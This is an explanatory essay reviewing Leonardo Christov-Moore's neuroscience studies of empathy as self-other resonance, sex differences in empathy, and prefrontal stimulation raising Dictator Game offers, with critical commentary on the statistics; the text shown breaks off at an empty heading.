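# Leonardo Christov-Moore's research on empathy and generosity, and its use in arguments about AI alignment

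## What does it mean to call empathy a simulation, and does it predict generosity?

Leonardo Christov-Moore is a neuroscientist who studies how people come to share or understand what others feel (empathy) and whether this makes them treat others better. Christov-Moore earned a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2015 under the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni, moved to the University of Southern California, and now works at the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. The UCLA work compared people's brain activity with how much money they would give to strangers. Christov-Moore later turned to artificial empathy and what a machine would need in order to have it.

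Psychologists usually divide empathy into affective and cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling or sensation, mostly without deliberate thought. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, believes or intends, without necessarily sharing it. Someone who sees a needle go into a stranger's hand may flinch and feel a twinge in their own, which is affective empathy. They may also notice that the stranger looks bored and conclude that the needle doesn't hurt much, which is cognitive empathy.

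Christov-Moore calls the flinch self-other resonance, meaning the reflexive sharing of others' sensations, emotions and actions. The term covers a little more than affective empathy usually does, because it includes unconscious copying, such as crossing your arms when the person opposite crosses theirs. A nurse who flinched at every needle would struggle to do the job. On this account, top-down control holds the flinch back. Other brain systems, chiefly prefrontal ones, regulate reflexive responses according to context or by default.

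### From sharing a feeling to giving money

Calling empathy a simulation means that observers partly re-create another person's state in themselves rather than only reasoning about it. The idea grew out of the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in the frontal and parietal lobes that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Brain imaging then showed that some whole brain regions respond both to a person's own pain, disgust or emotion and to the sight of someone else experiencing the same thing. Christov-Moore thinks this overlap is probably the basis in the brain for self-other resonance.

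In his doctoral dissertation, *Prosocial Decision Making* (2015), Christov-Moore extended the idea from feelings to choices. If people process a stranger's pain partly as they process their own, perhaps they process the stranger's gains and losses that way too. They would then value the stranger's welfare somewhat as they value their own, and would be more inclined to act prosocially, which means giving something up to benefit others.

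In the dissertation, Christov-Moore asked why, if resonance is a reflex, people don't constantly mimic and feel everything around them, and why the suffering of someone they hate leaves them fairly cold. The proposed answer is that resonance is always controlled to some degree, and that this control tightens or loosens with context. Patients with certain kinds of prefrontal damage imitate other people compulsively, which fits the idea that imitation is normally inhibited. Group membership, closeness and trust also affect both how strongly people resonate with someone and how generously they treat them.

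In the full account, a person sees someone else's state, partly re-creates it, and then gives that person's welfare more weight, while top-down control adjusts the weight. But overlapping brain activity may not amount to shared feeling, and shared feeling may not lead to action. The empathy researcher Claus Lamm made the second point at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025), saying that being able to feel another's emotions does not necessarily lead to prosocial behaviour.

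### The 2016 imaging study

Christov-Moore and Iacoboni (2016), in *Self-Other Resonance, Its Control and Prosocial Inclinations*, tested the chain on 20 adults aged 18 to 35. They did two tasks in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. In one, participants watched videos of a hand being pierced by a syringe, touched by a cotton bud, or left alone. Nobody told them to empathise. In the other, they saw angry, fearful, happy and sad faces, and either just looked or copied the expression. People can deliberately call up some of an emotion by copying the expression that goes with it.

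Outside the scanner, the same people played the Dictator Game, in which one person divides money with another, who cannot refuse the division, so there is no strategic reason to offer anything. Each participant saw 24 profiles, one at a time, and had $10 to divide with each player. The profiles showed a neutral face, a name and a yearly income of either $18,000–$30,000 or $70,000–$200,000. Twelve of them represented real people in Los Angeles who would receive what participants gave them, and participants kept their own share from three randomly chosen rounds. To keep concern for reputation from influencing their choices, participants played alone in a room without cameras, under an ID number, and a researcher they never met scored the results.

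The average offer was $6.18 to poorer players and $2.63 to richer ones. Individuals varied a lot around both averages, and people who gave more to the poor also tended to give more to the rich.

In the needle task, generous participants showed stronger responses in primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and pain on one's own body, and in nearby parietal cortex and the posterior insula, which are also involved in feeling pain. Less generous participants showed stronger responses in left motor cortex and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a frontal area that helps regulate behaviour. In the face task, Christov-Moore and Iacoboni compared responses to copying faces with responses to looking at them. Participants with stronger responses in the left amygdala, which is central to emotion, and in some face-processing and memory areas gave more to poorer players. Those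 with stronger responses in the DLPFC and the right temporoparietal junction, which helps people control their imitation of others, gave less to richer players.

Activity in resonance areas was associated with giving to people who needed money, and activity in control areas was associated with giving less to people who didn't.

The connectivity results are less consistent. Christov-Moore and Iacoboni tested whether two brain areas became more closely coupled during a task, and whether that coupling correlated with offers. The needle task gave no significant result. They suggested that it lacked statistical power, since it split the same scanning time between three conditions instead of two. In the face task, people whose left amygdala became more tightly coupled to the anterior cingulate cortex during imitation made lower offers. The researchers interpreted this as emotion regulation reducing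 generosity.

### How far the correlations go

Christov-Moore and Iacoboni deliberately did not scan participants while they were deciding what to give, so that the game would stay private. The study therefore cannot show that resonance was at work in those decisions. It shows a link between how people responded to needles and faces in the scanner and how they behaved in the game outside it.

The questionnaires don't help much to explain the offers. Scores on an altruism questionnaire correlated with neither the offers nor the brain data. On a separate empathy questionnaire, sympathy for people in distress correlated with offers to poorer players, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.0475). Offers to richer players correlated more strongly with personal distress, a tendency to get upset oneself when others suffer. It is hard to see why that tendency would make anyone generous to a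 person earning $150,000. Participants' household income correlated with their offers at 0.42 for poorer players and 0.36 for richer ones. Neither correlation was significant, but with only 20 participants, that is weak grounds for ruling out income as a factor.

It is also unclear whether the needle results are specific to pain. They came from comparing the pierced hand with the untouched hand. The correlations became much weaker when Christov-Moore and Iacoboni compared the pierced hand with the hand touched by a cotton bud, which is a better test of pain itself. They took this to mean that people resonate with touch as well. If so, the finding is as much about seeing a hand touched as about seeing it hurt.

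The sorting of brain areas into "resonance" and "control" is also inconsistent across studies. Motor cortex counted as a control area here because stimulating it can relieve pain, but Christov-Moore's 2020 study put it in the resonance network. The anterior cingulate counted here as a regulator of emotion, but in the 2017 study it was part of the emotional response to others' pain. If researchers can put an area in either category, a correlation of either sign will fit the theory. The DLPFC, the temporoparietal junction, somatosensory cortex and the amygdala are classified more consistently, and none of them had a correlation with the wrong sign.

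Christov-Moore and Iacoboni considered that an unmeasured third factor might drive both the brain responses and the giving. For example, some people might have been more attentive to everything. They argued that extra attention would not explain why control areas responded less in generous people, or why attentive people would give more to the rich. They also cited a 2014 experiment in which people gave more when a second task occupied their minds. They called the third-factor explanation "not entirely implausible" but less economical than their own, from which they had predicted the split between poorer and richer players.

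This is a decent answer to the worry about attention. It doesn't address other possible explanations, such as a general attitude to money or a wish to be a good participant, and a sample of 20 is too small to distinguish those from resonance.

### Moral dilemmas and resting brains

One follow-up, *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017), tested whether the response to needles also predicts a refusal to do harm. Nineteen adults watched the needle videos in the scanner and, at least a month later, judged ten moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry. Smothering the baby saves everyone from murder in one version, and only from forced labour in the other.

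Having both versions allows two separate scores, one for maximising good outcomes (U) and one for rejecting harm whatever the outcome (D):

U = P(reject harm when it does not pay) − P(reject harm when it saves lives)

D = P(reject harm when it saves lives) ÷ (1 − U)

People with stronger activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area involved in observing and imitating actions, had higher D scores. The anterior cingulate and anterior insula, which are usually associated with the unpleasantness of pain, responded to the videos or similar ones but did not predict D. No area predicted U. Because participants had only watched the needle, Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that refusing to harm reflects concern for the victim, not just a dislike of doing the harm oneself. They acknowledged that they had not asked participants what they felt during the videos, so the response might have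 been self-centred, and that the sample may have been too small to detect a role for the emotional areas.

The paper reports an average U of −0.41. By the formula, that would mean participants rejected harm *more* often when it saved lives than when it achieved little, which is close to absurd. A stray minus sign or reversed coding seems more likely. Reversed coding would make the D scores wrong too.

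In *Predicting Empathy From Resting State Brain Connectivity*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2020) dropped the tasks and scanned 58 adults for six minutes while they looked at a cross and let their minds wander. The researchers reasoned that if resonance and control interact in a stable way in each person, the pattern should be visible even at rest. They trained a statistical model on all but ten participants, used it to predict the empathy questionnaire scores of those ten, and repeated this until they had predictions for everyone.

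Connections across the resonance and control networks predicted empathic concern, the questionnaire's measure of sympathy, with a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual scores (roughly 5% of the variance). Connections within the network for bodily sensation and movement predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.37 (roughly 14%). The 0.22 correlation was narrowly significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.0475). Networks assembled from random brain regions did not predict empathic concern, which is reassuring. But this kind of model cannot identify which connections matter or in which direction, so the result does not show whether control restrains concern. The predicted outcome was also a questionnaire score rather than actual giving.

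### Is the overlap really shared feeling?

All of these studies depend on the assumption that when the same brain area responds to my pain and to yours, I am in some sense sharing your pain. That assumption has been seriously challenged in the last decade.

The main challenge came from Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. They pointed out that the areas usually cited as shared, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate, are active in many tasks unrelated to pain, so overlap there is weak evidence of a shared representation of pain. They instead examined fine-grained patterns of activity across the whole brain. In their main experiment, 28 people felt painful heat on the arm and foot, and also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining that the injuries were their own.

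A brain-activity pattern developed earlier for felt pain distinguished high from low heat in every participant, but did no better than chance at distinguishing more from less severe injuries in the pictures. A new pattern trained on the pictures distinguished the severity of the injuries but not the level of heat. The two patterns were essentially uncorrelated across the brain, and Krishnan and colleagues replicated the separation in a further study. In their view, people understand another's pain mostly through systems for thinking about other minds.

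This is a problem for Christov-Moore's scheme. The pattern that tracked others' pain drew on the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, both of which Christov-Moore counts as control areas, part of the brake. If people use these areas to represent how badly someone else is hurting, then "brake" describes at best part of what the areas do.

Defenders of shared pain can reasonably reply that a pattern trained on felt pain could miss the neurons that also respond to seeing pain. *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour* (Gallo, Paracampo and colleagues, 2018) notes that in decades of work on mirror neurons for action, only about 10% of the neurons that help perform an action also respond to seeing it. If pain works the same way, the pattern would mostly pick up the other 90%. Settling this would take recordings from single neurons, which scanners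 can't provide.

Newer evidence has not settled the question. Fallon, Roberts and Stancak (2020), in *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, pooled 39 imaging studies with 1,112 participants and, as their title suggests, found partial support for each side. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* (2026) reports similar patterns for felt and observed pain in the insula and cingulate of 54 people, which is evidence against Krishnan's result. But similar patterns could reflect something less specific than pain, and *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) lists general arousal and negative emotion as the alternative explanations.

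Drug studies can test for a link without relying on brain scans, by changing people's own pain and seeing whether their empathy changes with it. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone, which blocks the body's own opioids, and expected both pain and empathy to increase. Instead, participants rated their own shocks as less painful and found another person's shocks less unpleasant to witness, although their estimates of how much the other person hurt did not change significantly. The two effects occurred together, which gives some support for a common mechanism. However, they were the opposite of what the team predicted, so it is unclear what the drug did, and a technical fault left the team without usable brain data.

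Mirror-neuron measures have a similar record. Across the literature, they correlate moderately with both affective and cognitive empathy, but the results vary with the recording method and the type of action observed. *Empathic Dimensions Influence Motor Resonance Magnitude During Transitive but Not Intransitive Action Observation* (2025) reports that empathy scores were associated with motor resonance when people watched actions directed at an object, but not when they watched other movements.

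The 2016 correlations with generosity could hold even if Krishnan is right, because a brain response can predict giving without being a copy of anyone's pain. But we would have to give up the explanation that people are generous because they have partly re-created the other person's state.

### Interfering with the chain

The best test is to tamper with one link and see what happens to the giving. Gallo and colleagues did this for somatosensory cortex. Their participants saw a woman receive painful stimulation of varying strength, either a belt striking her hand or a shock that showed only on her face. On each trial they had €6 and could give some of it up to weaken the next one. (She was working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings.)

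The team then applied magnetic pulses to the hand area of somatosensory cortex in 15 people. With sham stimulation, donations were closely related to how much pain was visible in the hand. Real stimulation weakened this relationship, reducing the slope from 0.54 to 0.45, but had no effect when the pain showed only in the face. In another experiment, electrical stimulation meant to boost activity in the same area made people slightly better at judging how much the hand hurt.

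So somatosensory cortex does contribute to helping, but the average donation did not change. Gallo and colleagues concluded that the area helps people perceive how much pain someone is in, and that the decision about how to use this information happens elsewhere. They suggested that average giving might depend more on trait sympathy and attitudes to money. Christov-Moore's chain requires a larger role, because resonance is supposed to make people give more weight to another person's welfare as well as perceive it more accurately.

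Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, found a similar pattern in people who say they physically feel the pain they see in others. As the pain increased, 13 such people raised their donations more steeply than 18 other participants did.

Christov-Moore's dissertation had already included the most direct test. If resonance drives generosity, an exercise that strengthens resonance should raise offers in the Dictator Game. In a study of 34 people, the exercise did not raise offers, though it narrowed the spread of offers to poorer players. Christov-Moore allowed that a longer or stronger exercise might still work. The theory also holds that certain prefrontal areas restrain resonance, and disrupting those areas with magnetic stimulation did raise offers.

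## Do women and men differ in empathy, and what would that show?

Two years before the imaging study of generosity, Christov-Moore had approached the same question by looking at differences between women and men. If sharing other people's feelings makes people generous, a group that shares feelings more should also give more. Women are the obvious group to look at, since many people already believe they are more empathetic than men. In *Empathy* (2014), Christov-Moore, Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on animals, infants and adults to find out whether sex differences in empathy have biological roots or come only from what boys and girls learn is expected of them. They also wanted to use the differences to work out how empathy is built.

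For the second aim, they proposed testing whether the sexes differ consistently in affective empathy and prosocial behaviour, but less consistently in cognitive empathy. If so, they suggested, affective empathy may be what drives prosocial behaviour. By the end of the review, they thought the evidence roughly fit this pattern of differences.

This is a weak test of cause, because women and men differ in many ways at once, including income, hormones, upbringing and height. Women are shorter on average, but if they also give more, that doesn't show that being short makes people generous. A better test would check whether women with more affective empathy give more than other women, whether the same is true among men, and whether women and men with equal affective empathy give the same amount. The "less consistent" results for cognitive empathy could also mean that researchers have measured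 it less. The review mentions that few studies test adults' understanding of other minds, because researchers assume adults have already mastered it.

The test also needs its premises to be true, and some of them are shakier than the review suggests.

### Mice, newborns and mothers

The argument that the difference is biological relies on animals, because they don't learn human gender roles. In a 2006 experiment by Langford and colleagues, mice of both sexes writhed more when they watched a familiar mouse in pain. When the other mouse was a stranger, only the males writhed less. Christov-Moore and colleagues saw a parallel with human studies in which men's empathy depends more on who is suffering than women's does. But in a 2010 experiment, Langford and colleagues found that female mice approached cagemates in pain more often than males did, and did not approach strangers in pain. So whether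 female mice respond to strangers depends on whether the measure is writhing or approaching. Few animal studies have compared the sexes, usually because the samples were small or all of one sex.

Human newborns cry when they hear another baby cry, but not when they hear control sounds, so they aren't just reacting to noise. Studies from the 1970s found that girls were more likely to do this and cried for longer. That is decent evidence of an early difference, because newborns have had hardly any upbringing and can't be trying to seem caring. But crying when someone else cries is very different from giving them money.

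The review also concludes that the difference is stable from birth onwards, but later evidence gives this claim less support. *Empathy in Preschoolers* (2023) reports no significant difference between boys and girls in their mothers' ratings of affective, cognitive or behavioural empathy. When the children took a test, girls scored slightly higher on affective empathy, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

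Christov-Moore and colleagues favour the primary caretaker hypothesis to explain why such a difference would evolve. Young mammals depend on their mothers for a long time, and primate infants signal their needs with facial expressions, sounds and gestures. Mothers who read those signals well would have lost fewer infants. Fathers, who did less of the caring, would have been under less pressure to develop the same sensitivity.

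If caretaking produced the sex difference in empathy, the difference should shrink or reverse in species whose fathers are the main carriers of infants. Titi monkeys and owl monkeys are two examples, with fathers carrying infants up to 90% of the time. The review proposes this comparison for future work and cites no study that has made it. The closest finding concerns social play, not empathy. Grey wolves, which rear their young collectively, show no sex difference in social play, while domestic dogs do. This fits the general idea that sex differences follow social roles.

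### Reading faces and reading minds

The best-established difference is in recognising emotions. Hall, Gunnery and Schlegel (2025), in *Gender and Accuracy in Decoding Affect Cues*, pooled 1,011 studies in which 837,637 participants judged recorded faces, bodies and voices. Women and girls were more accurate on average, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.24). The gap did not vary significantly across nine countries and regions, and there was little sign of publication bias. Hall and colleagues left out 141 sources that gave only partial results or said only that the difference was not significant, so the true gap might be slightly smaller.

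A gap of 0.24 is small. If scores in both sexes follow a bell curve with the same spread, the two curves overlap by about 90%. A randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Results for perspective-taking are more mixed. Girls aged two to six did better than boys at working out that someone else has a false belief. In an experiment with adults, Russell and colleagues (2007) used 12 cartoons, half of which were funny only if you understood what a character was thinking. Men did better on these, but they also did better on the other half, which required only an understanding of physical events. Christov-Moore and colleagues concluded that any advantage women have in cognitive empathy is less obvious than their advantage in affective empathy.

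That conclusion depends on how you classify emotion recognition. The review's conclusions list it under affective empathy. Other researchers treat at least some of the same tests as measures of cognitive empathy, which seems reasonable, since you can identify a frightened face without feeling frightened. In *Sex and age differences in “theory of mind” across 57 countries* (2022), Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues used a test in which people judge someone's mental state from the eyes alone, and classed it as cognitive empathy. According to ZME Science, women scored higher on average in most of the countries, the sexes scored equally in 21, and men scored higher in none. If this test measures cognitive empathy, the sex difference in cognitive empathy is about as consistent as any in the field, and the pattern that the review's test requires largely disappears.

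### Who gives more?

The test also requires women to be consistently more prosocial. In the Dictator Game, Eckel and Grossman (1998) found that women gave twice as much as men to anonymous recipients. Croson and Buchan (1999) studied a game in which the experimenters tripled whatever the first player gave, and the second player decided how much to send back. Women sent back more than men, and said they felt obliged to return at least what they had received. But among first players, who had nothing to repay, women and men gave about the same. Ben-Ner and colleagues (2004) found that women gave less when the recipient was another woman.

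Andreoni and Vesterlund (2001) varied the price of giving. Each participant divided eight budgets of tokens, and a token could be worth more to the giver or more to the recipient. Women gave more than men when giving was expensive, and men gave more than women when it was cheap. The usual interpretation is that women tend to even out the payoffs, while men give more weight to how much each token is worth to each person. So which sex is more generous depends on the price of giving.

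Christov-Moore and colleagues knew about these conflicts but still thought that the games, taken together, showed more altruism in women. They also cited behavior outside the laboratory, where women volunteer more hours and donate more often. Men give larger amounts per person, possibly because they earn more, and help more when the task is risky or takes strength, such as pushing a stranger's car. I think women and men differ in the kind of help they give at least as much as in the amount. Christov-Moore's own brain-stimulation experiment found no significant effect of gender on giving.

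### Weaker resonance or stronger control?

Some studies in the review suggest that men can share feelings as readily as women but do so more selectively. Brehm and colleagues (1984) found that six- and seven-year-old boys donated more when told to imagine themselves in the needy person's place, while the instruction made no difference to girls. Singer and colleagues (2006) had people play a game fairly or unfairly, then scanned adults who watched those players in pain. In men, pain-related brain areas responded less to the unfair players, and some reward areas became active. The review therefore raised the possibility that men have more control over their empathy. In Christov-Moore's terms, lower average empathy in men could come from weaker resonance or from stronger top-down control.

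Christov-Moore and Iacoboni (2019), in *Sex differences in somatomotor representations of others’ pain*, tried to find out which. They analysed scans of 70 adults, 36 of them women, who had watched the needle videos. The scans came from the same UCLA participants as the earlier work on generosity and moral dilemmas. They mainly compared responses to the pierced hand with responses to the hand touched by a cotton bud.

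Women responded more strongly than men to the needle, relative to the cotton bud, in areas of motor and somatosensory cortex that include the hand area. No area responded more strongly in men. Christov-Moore and Iacoboni then checked whether these areas were more tightly coupled to prefrontal control areas in men, both during the task and at rest, and found no significant difference. They concluded that the sex difference lies mainly in resonance.

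However, the researchers also reported that the difference came from a drop in men's signal during the needle videos compared with the cotton-bud videos, which you might expect if men were suppressing the response. The connectivity result is the main evidence against suppression, but the needle task had shown no connectivity effect in 2016 either. Although the 2019 sample was larger, a null result from this task is still weak evidence that control played no part, and the paper allows that some form of suppression remains possible.

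The hand in the videos also looked male. Christov-Moore and Iacoboni argued that if people resonate more with someone like themselves, this should have raised the men's response. But the 2014 review concluded that men, unlike women, are more empathetic towards women than towards men, perhaps because men compete with each other. If so, men should respond less to a man's hand than to a woman's. Repeating the study with a woman's hand would help to show whether the male hand raised or lowered the men's response.

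The two researchers mentioned none of this when they explained the work to the public. In UCLA Health's *When watching others in pain, women's brains show more empathy*, Christov-Moore said the data suggest that females are "better at feeling others' pain", though nobody had asked the participants what they felt as they watched.

Participants rated their general empathy on a questionnaire after the scan. Women scored higher on personal distress (*d* = 0.71), on imagining themselves into fictional characters (0.53) and on empathic concern (0.43). The difference in perspective-taking (0.13) was not significant. This looks like the pattern from the review, but 70 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in perspective-taking. If the true difference were 0.21, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in seven.

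The brain responses don't explain the questionnaire scores either. Across all participants, responses in the brain areas where the sexes differed did not correlate significantly with any of the four scales. Among women alone, they correlated with perspective-taking, the one scale on which the sexes did not differ, but that correlation was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

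### What people say about themselves

Larger questionnaire studies find a bigger gap between women and men in the emotional side of empathy than in perspective-taking. Among 513 medical students in *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* (2024), women scored higher than men by 0.53 on empathic concern, 0.40 on personal distress and 0.21 on perspective-taking. *The Chinese version of the cognitive, affective, and somatic empathy scale* (2018) reports gaps of 0.33 for affective and 0.17 for cognitive empathy among 860 children. Even with a gap of 0.53, the largest of these, the scores of the two sexes overlap by about 79%, and a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about a third of the time. However, *Psychometric Validation of an Arabic‐Language Version of the Pictorial Empathy Test* reports no significant difference among young adults in Tunisia.

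Questionnaires may exaggerate sex differences in empathy because people know what they are being asked. Caring about others is part of the stereotype of women, so women may be more willing to report it and men more likely to play it down. Eisenberg and Lennon made this case in a 1983 review. They found the clearest sex differences when people rated their own empathy, and inconsistent ones when researchers measured heart rate, sweating or facial expressions.

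Expectations can change performance as well as self-description. Klein and Hodges (2001) asked people to work out what someone else was feeling. Women did better than men if they had filled in a sympathy questionnaire beforehand, but not if they filled it in afterwards. In an experiment by Horgan and Smith (2006), women judged other people's behaviour less accurately than men when they thought the test measured skill at military interrogation. Men did worse when they thought it measured skills needed in social work.

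Christov-Moore and colleagues discuss all three papers and reply that motivation can't explain differences in newborns, in animals or in people's responses to faces shown too briefly to notice. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the whole difference is an act, but it doesn't show that the gap in adults' self-ratings is real, or how large it would be without the stereotype.

The review cites Michalska and colleagues (2013) twice, once for sex differences in empathy that are stable across life and once for differences that grow with age, without mentioning that the study's brain and pupil measures showed neither. The researchers gave 65 children aged 4 to 17 an empathy questionnaire and scanned them while they watched animated clips of people getting hurt. Girls rated themselves as more empathetic, and the gap widened with age. But the researchers found no sex difference in brain responses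 or pupil dilation, and no sign of one emerging as children grew older. They suggested that earlier findings may reflect girls' and women's greater willingness to report empathy. A sample of 65 could easily miss a small difference, so the study doesn't refute the 2019 result in adults, but it should have made the review more cautious.

*Reexamining empathy in autism* (2022), a much larger study, directly compared people's cognitive and emotional empathy scores, and the review's test depends on the balance between the two. It covered about 4,900 people, many of them autistic. Among those without autism, men leaned slightly towards cognitive empathy and women showed no significant lean. The direction agrees with Christov-Moore and colleagues, but sex accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in that balance.

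## Does disrupting prefrontal cortex make people more generous?

Brain scans can show that people with more active prefrontal control areas give less, but not that this activity causes them to give less. Testing that requires disrupting those areas and measuring how much people give. Offers should fall if prefrontal cortex mainly restrains selfishness, and rise if it mainly restrains an impulse to share.

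Christov-Moore, Sugiyama and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing generosity by disrupting prefrontal cortex*, tested these two predictions against each other. They presented the question as a version of the dispute between Hobbes, who thought civilisation improves a bad human nature, and Rousseau, who thought it spoils a good one. The paper appeared online in March 2016 and in print a year later.

### Forty seconds of magnetic pulses

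The researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field that sets off small electric currents in the brain tissue underneath. Theta burst stimulation delivers five bursts of three pulses every second. The continuous form runs without a break for 40 seconds, for a total of 600 pulses. In motor cortex, where researchers can check the effect by measuring muscle twitches, this usually makes the tissue harder to excite for up to an hour. Stimulating prefrontal cortex produces no twitches to measure, so researchers mostly assume that it responds in the same way.

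The team randomly assigned 58 participants, with an average age of 21, to stimulation of one of three areas: the right DLPFC (19 people), the DMPFC (19), or MT/V5 (20), a visual area not expected to affect generosity. They took the exact stimulation sites from the 2016 imaging study. Five to seven minutes after stimulation, participants played the Dictator Game alone, for real money, with the same mix of richer and poorer recipients as before. They had five seconds to look at each profile and five more to press a number from 0 to 10.

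| Area stimulated | People | Mean offer to poorer players | Mean offer to richer players | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT/V5 (control) | 20 | $5.29 | $1.22 | $3.26 |
| DMPFC | 19 | $6.88 | $1.98 | $4.43 |
| DLPFC | 19 | $5.85 | $3.00 | $4.43 |

Assuming equal numbers of rich and poor players, both prefrontal groups gave about 36% more than the controls. The university's press account, which Neuroscience News carried as *Are We Hard Wired for Altruism?*, puts the increase at 50%, but it isn't clear where that number came from.

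### One brake or two?

Disrupting the DLPFC more than doubled offers to richer players, while disrupting the DMPFC raised offers to poorer players by 30%. Christov-Moore and colleagues concluded that both areas restrain generosity. On their account, the DLPFC applies contextual control, which reduces giving when the situation counts against it, such as when the recipient has a high income. The DMPFC applies tonic control, a constant restraint regardless of the recipient. Tonic control would be easiest to see with poorer players, because contextual control limits giving to them less. They also cited earlier work suggesting that the DMPFC constantly suppresses automatic imitation.

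The DMPFC result doesn't fit the researchers' reason for choosing that site. They picked both prefrontal sites because, in the 2016 study, activity there was associated with giving less to rich players than to poor ones, so you would expect disrupting either site to help mainly the rich. When the DMPFC result went the other way, they explained it with a form of control that ignores income. That explanation might be right, but testing it requires a new experiment.

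The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of the two prefrontal groups either. Going by the published standard errors, their offers did not differ significantly, whether to richer or to poorer players (*t* is about 1.3 for both). In the press account, Christov-Moore went further than the paper, saying that people with a dampened DLPFC "temporarily lost the ability for social judgments to affect their behavior". But those people still gave nearly twice as much to poorer players as to richer ones.

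Later work gives further reason to doubt that the DMPFC constantly holds generosity back. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing the Roles of the Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex and Right Temporoparietal Junction*, assigned 107 adults to receive either a weak electric current meant to increase brain activity or sham stimulation. Stimulating the DMPFC made people more altruistic in a modified Dictator Game, but it should have made them less altruistic if the area constantly restrained generosity.

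### How solid is the result?

The overall difference between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.08), but the effect of stimulation depended significantly on the recipient's income (interaction p = 0.022). Follow-up tests gave p = 0.003 for the DLPFC group's offers to richer players and p = 0.036 for the DMPFC group's offers to poorer ones.

Both follow-up tests were one-tailed, so only a rise in offers could count as evidence of an effect. That is an odd choice for an experiment meant to find out whether offers go up or down. With two-tailed tests, the p-values double to about 0.006 for the DLPFC and 0.07 for the DMPFC, so only the DLPFC result remains significant.

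A bigger worry is that nobody measured how generous the participants were before the stimulation. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in a large experiment, but with about 20 people in a group, one group can easily start out less generous than the others. There is some reason to suspect that the control group did. Participants in the 2016 imaging study played the same game without stimulation, and their offers to poorer and richer players averaged $4.41, almost exactly what the two disrupted groups gave. The controls in this experiment averaged $3.26. Comparing separate small samples is a rough check, and the controls may have been typical of the people recruited for this experiment. But an unusually ungenerous control group would explain the data about as well as disruption making the other two groups more generous.

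Stimulation may also have simply confused people. When Live Science's *It Takes Effort to be Selfish* raised the question of side effects, Christov-Moore said there were no obvious ones and asked, "why would making you confused make you less selfish?" In this game it could, because someone pressing keys from 0 to 10 at random would give away $5 on average. That would raise offers to richer players, which were close to the floor at $1.22, and would hardly change offers to poorer players, which were already near $5. This is roughly what happened in the DLPFC group. However, getting from $1.22 to $3.00 this way would take random answers nearly half the time, and random answers can't explain why the DMPFC group offered poorer players as much as $6.88. Confusion is probably not the whole explanation, but the direction of the result doesn't rule it out.

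### Where is the empathy?

The paper attributes the extra giving to reflexive empathy released by the disruption. Christov-Moore said in the press account carried by Neuroscience News that disabling these areas seems to let people feel more for others.

The experiment didn't measure whether the stimulation made participants feel more for others. Participants filled in an empathy questionnaire after the game, and their scores did not significantly predict their offers. They had done pain and face tasks in a scanner about a week earlier, but Christov-Moore and colleagues left those results out of the analysis and did not measure resonance again after the stimulation. During the game, participants had only a photograph of a neutral face to resonate with. The researchers argue that thinking about a person may call up enough imagery to trigger resonance, and cite earlier studies that linked resonance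 to giving with similarly few cues.

The disrupted people gave more, but the idea that they also felt more is inferred from the earlier correlations. They could have made the same offers because they attended less to income or cared less about their own winnings. To tell these explanations apart, you would need to stimulate people and then measure both their response to the needle videos and their giving. If resonance is the link, the people whose response rose most should also give the most.

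### The Ultimatum Game

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down very unequal offers, giving up their own small share to stop the other player from keeping a large one.

In 2006, Knoch and colleagues used slower magnetic stimulation to dampen the DLPFC in people responding to offers. According to Biello's *Brain Zaps for Generosity*, almost 45% of men stimulated on the right side accepted the most unfair offers, compared with about 15% of those stimulated on the left and about 9% of controls. The usual interpretation is that the right DLPFC helps people resist the temptation to take whatever money they are offered, so disrupting it makes them more likely to accept unfair offers.

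Christov-Moore pointed out that accepting a bad offer in the Ultimatum Game also benefits the other player. Someone who accepts $2 out of $10 gains $2 but lets the proposer keep $8, so accepting could be an act of generosity. This is a fair point, since greed and kindness both lead people to accept.

Results from other games are much harder to describe as a release of generosity. In a 2009 experiment by Knoch and colleagues, people with a disrupted right DLPFC sent less money back to players who had trusted them with it, at least when their reputation was at stake. In a 2015 experiment by Soutschek and colleagues, they cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma.

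Some results don't fit the view that disruption makes people more generous or the view that it makes them greedier. In *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2012), 20 people could spend their own money to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. They spent slightly more on punishment after disruption of the right DLPFC than after sham stimulation (1.30 units against 1.14), though the difference was significant only when the researchers accounted for empathy scores. This is hard to explain by greed alone, which should have led people to keep their money, or by generosity, since they spent it on hurting someone.

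### Trying it again

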